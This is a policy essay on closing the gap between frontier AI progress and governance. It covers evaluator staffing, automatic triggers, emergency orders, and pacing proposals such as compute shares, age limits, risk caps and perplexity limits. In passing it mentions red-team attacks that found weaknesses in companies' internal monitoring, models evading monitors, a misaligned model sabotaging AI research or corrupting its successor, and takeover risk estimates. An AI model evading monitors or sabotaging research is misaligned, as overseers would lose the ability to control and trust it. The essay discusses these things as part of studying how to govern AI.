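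Even so, companies may accept evaluators more readily than limits on their work. SiliconANGLE's *Pacing AI won't solve the governance gap* (2026), a guest column by Emre Kazim, argues that verification "can coexist with a market that rewards speed", whereas collective restraint works against the market's incentives. Kazim co-founded a company that sells AI governance tools, but his point about incentives is sound. However, evaluators who can order companies to stop would meet much of the same resistance as limits on the pace of development.

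### Checking as fast as companies build

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how long a new generation of models took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. If developers start the next generation before anyone has resolved the questions about the last one, they build up what the paper calls "review debt". Each developer would also state in advance which reviews it must finish before taking the next step.

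METR's study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks by Bot Mutiny's figures, which gives a rough idea of the staff this would require. If a company produced a significant model every six weeks and each needed that much work, the reviews would occupy about five people full-time (28/6). Six METR employees could just about manage that if they did nothing else. Reviewing five companies would require more than 20 such people, who are scarce because the same companies want to hire them.

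Money can relieve part of the shortage. METR's *Updates* page reports that it raised around $71 million in funding commitments in six months, seven times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre. Governments can also charge the industry. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire more reviewers, and the median approval time for standard drugs had roughly halved by 2001. The drawback is that the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies that pay the fees.

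AI can do much of the reading that oversight requires. Claude examined 9.2 million suspicious transcripts for Anthropic, which would have taken one person about 380 working years at five minutes each. AI tools could similarly compare a company's logs with its promises every night, which no regulator could afford to do with people alone. They could also flag missing tests and draft incident reports.

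The difficulty is knowing what the AI missed. If people reread n random transcripts that the AI had cleared and find no problem, they can be 95% confident only that

rate of missed problems < 3/n

If a sample of 3,000 transcripts contains no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is 0.1%. Anthropic's search covered 481 million transcripts, so at that rate 481,000 of them could contain faults. Sampling can show that an AI auditor is good at finding common faults, but it cannot rule out a rare and terrible one.

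An AI auditor may also share the blind spots of the model it checks, particularly if both come from the same company. METR relied on Anthropic's own product when studying the company, using most of the free Claude access it received for data analysis. Using a model from another developer would reduce this problem. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, and later did the same at OpenAI with a Redwood Research employee, finding new weaknesses both times. For now, AI is more useful for choosing what people should read than for certifying that a company is safe.

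In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone, human or AI, can yet audit loss-of-control risk in the usual sense. Auditors compare a claim with a standard, but AI companies do not make standardised claims about this risk, and there is no settled method for measuring it. More staff would speed up the work but would not make its conclusions much more certain. They would still help with simpler questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised.

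### Duties that start automatically

A pre-agreed trigger is a duty that takes effect as soon as a defined condition holds, without a new decision. Company safety frameworks contain triggers, but a company can rewrite its own. A statute would apply the same trigger to every developer. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes triggers for ministries, courts and other public bodies that use AI. Particular capabilities or patterns of incidents would trigger tighter access, independent review or suspension. Officials would review the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the framework.

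US bank regulation has used this principle since 1991. After regulators let failing savings banks stay open in the 1980s, Congress tied specific duties to a bank's capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses. If capital falls to 2% of assets, regulators must normally put the bank under outside control within 90 days. The rule made it harder for regulators to delay. But the US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that bank failures still cost the deposit insurance fund heavily, because capital figures are a late sign of trouble and the rule therefore triggers action late.

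Suppose a company in California starts using a new model internally on day 0. The model can break into well-defended networks without help but has not yet harmed anyone. The table compares SB 53 with a hypothetical law. Under that law, if a model scores high on a standard hacking test, the company must file a report within a day, cut off the model's internet access immediately, and not use the model to train a successor. The company can appeal to an expert panel, which must decide within 14 days. The limits lapse after 30 days unless the regulator confirms them in writing.

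| Event | Present rules | Pre-agreed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see a worrying result | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Limits on the model begin | Day 70, if the company chooses | Day 15, by law |
| Regulator hears of the danger | As late as day 161 | Day 15 |
| Panel decides an appeal | No order to appeal against | Day 29 |
| Assessment is complete | Day 70 | Day 45 |
| Outsiders publish a view | About day 168 | Day 45, in the regulator's decision |

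The present timetable assumes that a company takes two weeks to notice a problem and eight to understand it, as OpenAI did in 2026. It also assumes the longest possible wait for a quarterly summary and a review that takes 14 weeks, as METR's misalignment review did. The trigger timetable assumes that the company appeals on day 15 and that evaluators already on site can finish in 30 days the work that took OpenAI 56 days. The 30-day estimate is the weakest assumption, but it does not affect when the limits begin. At METR's November rate, models' time horizons would be about 10% longer by day 15 and 2.8 times as long by day 161.

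Most of the gain in speed comes from acting before the assessment is finished, so false alarms are unavoidable. If 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and the test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others, it will flag 45 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the alarms will be false. That is tolerable if each one restricts the use of a company's model for a month, but it would be hard to defend if the restrictions had no set end date.

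The drug Makena shows how a provisional decision with no expiry date can remain in force after the evidence turns against it. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births, based on early evidence and on condition that the company run another trial. That trial's results, published in 2019, showed no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 because removing it required a long procedure. The same fast route had brought effective HIV drugs to patients years sooner. Acting on early evidence was reasonable in both cases, but Makena's approval should have lapsed unless the new trial supported it.

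### Triggers that companies avoid declaring

The imaginary timetable begins with a clear test result. Companies have reasons to avoid one, and they can do so by choosing easy tests, stopping their search or interpreting a borderline result in their own favour. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but Anthropic didn't declare the threshold met until November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and nothing suggests bad faith. But a company that would have to restrict its best model after a clear result will find it easy to believe that it needs another month of data.

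One remedy is for outside evaluators, rather than the company, to do the testing. They would choose the test and record the pass mark before seeing any results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. Another remedy, proposed by Kornbluh, is to reverse the burden of proof. A developer would have to show that its model meets safety standards, as a drug company must, and independent testers would verify this. If the developer skipped a test or disclosed nothing, that would count against it.

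Reversing the burden of proof works well when a good test exists. Today's tests are so saturated that perhaps no developer could prove that its best model falls below a threshold for automated research. The trigger would then apply to every frontier model and in effect become a licensing system. Legislators might want such a system, but they should adopt it openly.

Making the first consequence mild also helps. If crossing a threshold leads only to closer monitoring and monthly reports, a company loses little by admitting it early. Stricter limits can follow at a higher threshold or after outsiders confirm the result.

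### Technical rules that change on schedule

A broad statute can state a lasting duty and let experts set the details. Kornbluh describes a framework from Senator Mark Kelly in which agencies responsible for standards, defence, intelligence and health would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each level. They would have six months, compared with at least three years for Europe's AI standards.

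Agencies often miss such deadlines, so Kornbluh wants default rules that take effect if they do. Congress took this approach to hazardous waste in 1984, when it ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards in stages and banned companies from putting untreated waste in the ground if a standard was late. Companies usually gain from delay, but the ban meant they needed the standards to be finished. The agency issued the last major set on the day of the deadline, 8 May 1990, though it gave companies longer to comply where treatment plants were scarce. A comparable AI law might bar internal use of models above a certain capability until the testing standards existed.

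Delegating technical rules to agencies has become legally riskier in the United States. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so a developer could challenge each new technical rule as going beyond the statute. Kornbluh proposes putting specific duties in the law itself, which would make them easier to enforce but harder to update. Congress could ease this tradeoff by specifying which numbers an agency may change and by how much.

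Stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession, are more useful when regulators keep them up to date. In spring 2009 US regulators wrote new scenarios and tested the 19 largest banks in about ten weeks. They found that ten of the banks needed a combined $75 billion more capital, and gave them six months to raise it. The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had also used a stress test, but *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found that the regulator never updated a key part of its model while the test was in force, and that its scenario for falling house prices was too mild. The government had to take over both companies in September 2008.

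Companies can fairly object that rules which keep changing make planning impossible. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, addresses this by making some of its rules easier to change than others. Scientific panels report at least every four years, and a large majority of members can then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The new limits bind all members six months after formal notice, without another ratification. Adding a chemical requires a full amendment. Within five years, members had replaced a planned 50% cut in the main chemicals with a complete phase-out by 1996 for richer countries. An AI law could likewise let regulators revise test-score thresholds and reporting intervals every six months, while only the legislature could extend the law to new kinds of companies.

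Six months is still a long time in AI, but changing the rules much more often would leave companies preparing for requirements that were already out of date.

### Licensed private regulators

Governments struggle to hire enough specialists at public salaries. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark propose that private organisations regulate AI developers. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license organisations able to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. That regulator would write the detailed requirements, inspect the developer and enforce the rules. The government would check the regulators' results and could suspend or revoke their licences.

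Private regulators could pay market salaries, change their methods without waiting for a legislature, and compete to find cheaper ways of keeping models safe. A developer could switch regulators if it thought its own was unreasonable, but the danger is that it could also switch to escape a strict one. Some federal bills before Congress already rely on independent verification organisations.

The government is supposed to prevent this by measuring outcomes, but catastrophes are too rare for that to work. If a regulator's clients go ten years without one, the yearly risk could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Officials would have to judge regulators by near misses, surprise inspections and tests of whether they notice planted faults, which would require much of the expertise the scheme was meant to let the government do without.

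Europe regulates medical devices in a similar way. Manufacturers choose and pay private firms that governments have authorised to certify products. One such firm certified the quality system of the French company PIP, whose breast implants contained cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The scheme was quick but too lax, and the EU then introduced stricter rules for the certifying firms, including unannounced visits to manufacturers. Far fewer firms qualified and experts were scarce, and the resulting queues led the EU to postpone some deadlines to as late as 2028.

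A field experiment in India suggests a better way to pay inspectors. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories cut their pollution. Smoke is much easier to measure than misalignment, but the experiment strongly supports the pooled fund in *Who Can Say No?* and counts against letting AI companies choose their own auditors.

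Kornbluh proposes letting citizens sue companies that break the safety rules, as US environmental laws allow, and letting state attorneys general enforce federal requirements. They could act even if industry had captured the regulator or a president had told it to do nothing. But citizens can sue only over breaches they can discover, so the proposal depends on the reporting duties described earlier.

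### Emergency orders with an expiry date

Some dangers won't fit any trigger, so a regulator also needs the power to stop a model on its own judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend. A statute could similarly let an official halt a model for, say, 14 days, but require the official to give the company written reasons within two days and get approval from a court or expert panel for any longer halt. The June order against Fable 5 lasted about as long, but it had no set end date and Anthropic had no hearing.

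An emergency order can be issued quickly and still fail because it requires too little. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US aviation regulator issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond to the fault involved. In December, its own analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The regulator let the planes keep flying while Boeing, which had done much of the original safety checking itself, worked on new software. A second plane crashed in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people in total. In an AI emergency, regulators should therefore start with a measure that removes the danger, such as cutting a model's access to outside systems, and relax it as evidence comes in.

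Expiry dates also work only if someone knows enough about how a law is being used to object to its renewal. The US government relied on a section of the USA PATRIOT Act to collect phone records in bulk. That section was originally due to expire in 2005, but Congress renewed it several times while most of the public did not know how the government was using it. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress ended bulk collection when the section came up for renewal again in 2015.

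## Proposals to slow or schedule capability growth

Institutions can shorten their response lag only so far. Evaluators need weeks to study a model, courts have to hear both sides, and agencies need time to hire. But the growth in AI ability during a lag also depends on how fast AI improves, so a government can get the same benefit by slowing AI down. At the rate METR estimated in November, time horizons double every 3.6 months and grow 32-fold during an 18-month lag. Halving the lag and halving the pace have the same effect:

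2^(9/3.6) = 2^(18/7.2) ≈ 5.7

Pacing the frontier means controlling when companies develop AI above a given capability level. In July, more than a thousand AI company employees asked for the tools to do this. Proposals range from a two-week wait between models to an indefinite international ban. None of them does much about models already in use, so they complement faster governance but can't replace it.

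### Why companies don't slow down alone

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow its own work but not the work of others. A simple game shows why this matters. Companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. The two numbers in each cell show how good the outcome is for A and then for B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

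If B slows, A does better by racing (4 instead of 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective-action problem. A law that took 2 points from any company that raced would solve it, because racing would then yield 2 instead of the 3 from slowing if the other company slowed, and −1 instead of 0 if it raced.

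The companies may care more about safety than this table assumes. Suppose each is frightened enough of the technology that winning the race alone is worth only 2. A would then gladly slow down if B did, but would still be worse off slowing down alone. If p is the chance that B slows, A should slow when

3p > 2p + (1 − p), which means p > 1/2

In this version, a company needs only good evidence that its rivals will keep their word, so outside inspection could be enough without a penalty. Public statements by the heads of AI companies fit the second game better, but their behaviour fits both, because a company that distrusts its rivals races in either game.

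### Amodei's call and Anthropic's releases

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry must improve frontier capabilities more slowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues record how his rivals responded. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and matched Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. Amodei thought a global agreement unlikely, and expected the perceived need to stay ahead of China to limit how far democracies would slow down.

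Anthropic continued to improve its models, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in late September and the record-setting Claude Fable 5.2 in November. It also had stronger unreleased models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, identified three of them, dated August, September and November, in charts Anthropic published in December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2.

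Someone who wants every company to slow down can consistently refuse to slow down alone, for the reason shown in the first table. The September essay was not itself a slowdown. Anthropic's first actual delays came on 30 November, with Amodei's 14-day waiting period for new frontier models. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Six weeks is about the time between the releases of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic could still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning during the delay, so its overall progress may be delayed by less than that.

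### Four ways to slow American companies

A week after the employees' statement, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the US government. The group had spent less than a week on the proposals and called them tentative. It would start with the simplest option and move towards ones that are harder to run but better if run well. It would use either compute shares or an age limit, but not both.

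| Option | Measure | Who checks | How a company could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | 100% of computing power goes to outside customers | Outside or government auditors | Generate training data now to use after the pause |
| Compute shares | For example, at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors with extensive internal access; anyone can read the published research | Get a "customer" to produce training data and send it back |
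| Age limit | Models used for AI research finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors who review what models are doing | Disguise AI research as other work |
| Risk cap | Estimated existential risk per month | Several outside assessors, whose estimates are averaged | Pressure the assessors to give low estimates |

**The pause** would let companies use their chips only to run models for customers. Companies use the same chips to train models, so training would stop, and any chips not needed to serve customers would stand idle. Companies could keep selling their current models, and their engineers would still find cheaper ways to run them. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could order a pause with almost no preparation, and sees it as a stopgap until a more flexible system is ready.

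**Compute shares** of 70% and 25% would leave 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since many projects are both, so the proposal would make companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and give the benefits to its competitors. But if companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions and start the safety share at about 5%. To stop companies from getting training data through customers, it would ban them from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do with their models.

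The main drawback is that most of the extra time would come early. If the shares made every stage of progress take three times as long, a stage that would have taken a year would gain two years, while a later stage that would have taken a month would gain only two months. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay at the end, when AI is most dangerous and can also do the most useful safety research.

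**The age limit** would have more effect later. At METR's November rate, a nine-month-old model has a time horizon between a fifth and a sixth as long as the newest model's. In early December 2026, the rule would have limited researchers to models finished by early March, roughly the generation of Claude Opus 4.6. This would slow progress only slightly if AI contributes little to AI research, but sharply if it contributes a great deal. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself should therefore have little to lose by accepting the rule.

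The age limit would also probably reverse the current order, in which companies use models internally before the public gets them. A new model could spend months with the public before it helped to build its successor. Outsiders would have time to find its faults, and a model with bad aims would have to wait longer for a chance to sabotage AI research. Nine months is about 20 times as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait. Enforcement would depend on whether auditors could recognise AI research in a model's activity. Exceptions for safety work and testing would be useful, but companies could also claim them for research that the limit is meant to prevent.

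**The risk cap** would limit the danger directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would set the maximum allowed. A company with good evidence of safety could move faster. Companies would also have a reason to choose safer but less efficient methods, or to withdraw a model caught trying to corrupt its successor.

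The AI Futures Project gives an example with three companies, each allowed about 1% risk a month. The transition it has in mind starts when AI fully automates coding and ends when AI beats top experts at almost every intellectual task, which it supposes would take 18 months at full speed. If each month's risk at each company is independent, the total is

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

The AI Futures Project supposes that full speed would carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and it acknowledges that even its cap is enormously high. US aviation rules, by contrast, allow a catastrophic failure condition at most about once in a billion flight hours.

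Another problem with a monthly limit is that a slowdown adds months over which risk accumulates. If pacing stretched the same transition to 30 months and every company stayed at 1% a month, the total risk would rise to about 60%. Regulators should therefore limit the risk over the whole transition and lower the monthly limit as the transition gets longer. To keep the total to 10% over 18 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.2% a month.

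No assessor can yet measure risk to a fraction of a percent, and METR's pilot study of four companies gave no numerical estimate. A risk cap is also the easiest option for a hostile government to abuse, because officials could pressure assessors to find a company they dislike too risky, whereas a compute share applies equally to every company. The unexplained order against Fable 5 makes this a serious concern.

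The options that track danger most closely are therefore the hardest to check. A power to limit capability growth, like the one in the SAFE AI Act, would still need a method like these. An age limit or compute shares look much more practical for a regulator starting soon. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree on whether to slow down aggressively now or wait until AI can fully automate coding, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They all favour trials now, starting with a safety share of 5% to 20%.

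### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability, and that labs be required to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

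The essay pointed to a measure that Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that companies should compare models by how well they predict text, measured by log-perplexity, and published OpenAI's own measurements as a start. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his suggestion that developers agree not to cross a limit until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be.

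In a short commentary on the essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh, because Pachocki named a measurable quantity and a type of milestone. But OpenAI had not committed to a number or said who would decide whether a company had passed it. Without those, each company in the payoff table still has to guess what the others will do.

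### What perplexity measures

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a score. The surprisal of a token is −log₂(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Pretraining loss is the average surprisal over a text of T tokens, and perplexity is 2 raised to that power:

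loss = −(1/T) × [log₂(p₁) + log₂(p₂) + … + log₂(p_T)]

perplexity = 2^loss

Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5.

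This measure has advantages over the other triggers lawmakers have tried. It takes longer to reach its limit than most benchmarks do. Unlike a compute threshold, it reflects improvements in algorithms, since a more efficient training method lowers perplexity without using more operations.

Companies divide text into tokens differently, so the perplexities of their models can't be compared directly. Suppose two models both give a certain word a probability of 1/4. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, though it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing perplexity per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Dividing the total surprisal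 by the number of characters, rather than tokens, removes this distortion. The companies would also need to test their models on the same text, which a third party could keep secret.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had three drawbacks as a basis for limits. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports the drawbacks along with his figures.

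His first objection is that loss does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability scale. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. OpenAI's own graph supports this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the switch to reasoning models. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, which makes a limit on it more useful now than in 2025.

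Kaplan also argues that a company could easily evade a limit by changing its training in a way that worsens the model's loss but not its capabilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, because the formula takes the logarithm of the letter's probability, which would be zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was meant to evade the limit.

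He also worries that a limit on pretraining, though meant to improve safety, would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: how capable a finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together these cover the danger much better than loss does, but they are harder to measure, as METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration showed. A useful standard might use loss as an early warning and test the finished model before deciding what the company may do with it.

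If closed models behave like open-weight ones, a limit on perplexity would at best cut the pace of progress roughly in half. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked at open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The limit's actual effect could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money into other ways of improving their models.

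Larsen and colleagues consider the limit incomplete because they think companies might already be able to build a superhuman AI researcher from today's pretrained models. They still support it because they would rather start with an imperfect standard and amend it. Halving the pace of capability growth would help governance keep up as much as halving every response lag.

### Would China win?

The usual objection to slowing American companies is that Chinese ones would overtake them, and the White House has sided with this objection. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms the White House offered AI companies in September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls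 to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead. It puts that lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by distilling American models and using American algorithms. If China came close, the United States could speed up again. Racing also helps less if China can steal the results, and American companies cannot yet protect their models against a capable state. Pausing to improve security might even increase the effective American lead.

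The United States could slow down for up to a year without losing to China, if the AI Futures Project is right about how much Chinese developers depend on American work. That year is a guess, and the safe period is shorter if they depend less. The United States can use it only once, and only an agreement with China could allow a much longer slowdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites. Those governments were at least as hostile to each other as the American and Chinese governments are today, but missiles are easier to count than training runs.

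### What a delay would cost

Altman and Brockman want limits, but they also think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI because it is already speeding up science and helping to find treatments. A slowdown delays these benefits, and some people will die waiting for them.

A rough calculation shows how large the risk has to be to justify this. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that a one-year delay meant AI failed to prevent a tenth of those deaths, or 6 million. Eight billion people are alive today, so the delay would save more lives than it cost if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than

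6 million / 8 billion = 0.075%

Anyone who thinks the risk is several percent, and that a year of preparation would reduce it noticeably, should accept the delay, but not someone who thinks the risk is negligible or that the year would change nothing. People disagree mostly about how large the risk is and how much the extra time would help, and much less about how to weigh lives.

How much customers would lose from a slowdown also depends on its design. Under compute shares, customers could get more access to existing models than they have now, because most of the chips would have to be used to run those models. The age limit would not directly delay any public release.

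### Would the leaders stay ahead?

Limits could protect the companies that are already ahead. Established developers can afford auditors and lobbyists, and they would help write the standard. OpenAI, which has more than a billion weekly users, could easily meet a requirement to use 70% of its computing power for outside customers, but a new company with no customers could not. Regulators would have to exempt small developers or give them time to grow.

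A ceiling on capability would stop the leaders first and let everyone else catch up, so it would probably make the market more competitive while it lasted. A private agreement among the leaders to improve their products more slowly is more worrying. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and customers would have good reason to be suspicious of such an agreement. This is another reason for a government to set the limits.

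### Can anyone check?

Outsiders could probably verify a slowdown in large training runs inside one country, although some critics doubt that they could verify any slowdown. Such runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and auditors with employee-level access could compare a company's records with its electricity use and its customers' bills. The AI Futures Project thinks that harsh penalties, interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce the customer share.

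Better algorithms are much harder to control, because a few researchers can develop them with little computing power. Auditors may also miss forbidden research by AI agents, since METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. Countries would worry about each other's secret data centres. The AI Futures Project wants governments to develop hardware to check compliance now, such as devices on a data centre's network that show whether it is training models or only running them. If an agreement came before the hardware was ready, countries might have to switch off most of their chips to reassure each other.

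### Time gained and not used

A slowdown helps only if people use the extra time. Europe's standards bodies missed their deadline by more than a year, and Congress could end an extra year with the same bills still in committee. Meanwhile, companies would keep finding better methods that they were not allowed to use, building up a store of unused progress that researchers call an overhang. If the limit ended suddenly or one company broke it, capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend.

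Larsen and colleagues accept that almost every form of pacing creates an overhang, which could let capabilities jump when the limits are lifted. Limits on training leave better algorithms unused, and compute shares leave chips that companies could quickly switch back to research. Larsen and colleagues argue that a slowdown is harmful overall only if this jump does more harm than the earlier delay did good, and that regulators can lift limits gradually. They would also restrict algorithmic research itself, which is much more intrusive.

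Pachocki's idea of tying each limit to a milestone helps because a company that wants to go further must finish the safety work first. The milestone must be one that a company could fail to meet, or the limit becomes a formality. Governments would also need milestones, such as having evaluators in place at every frontier company before the limit rises. Nobody has yet proposed what should happen if the companies meet their milestone but the government misses its own.

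### Those who want neither, and those who want a halt

Some people in the industry reject pacing because they think the real problem is bad engineering. They want companies to fix their controls and let independent evaluators question them, as auditors question their accounts. Rosenbacke and colleagues also support independent evaluation and do not call for a slowdown. They think who has the authority to stop a model matters more than how fast the average model improves. Their position is reasonable as long as reviews can keep up with new models. But a supervisor who has to finish each review before the next model goes ahead will slow the company down, even if the policy is not called pacing.

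Others think pacing is far too weak. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, even if it were developed more slowly. They want an international halt under which nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

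The best argument for a halt comes from the AI Futures Project's own example of pacing. In that example, even a well-run system would leave a risk of around 40% that people permanently lose control of AI, which no public would accept from any other industry. The AI Futures Project chose that figure because it assumed that the United States would be acting alone and had to stay ahead of China. It argues that an international agreement could gain years or decades and allow a much lower limit on risk. A halt would need the same agreement with stricter inspections, and would have to last until someone found a safe method, however long that took.
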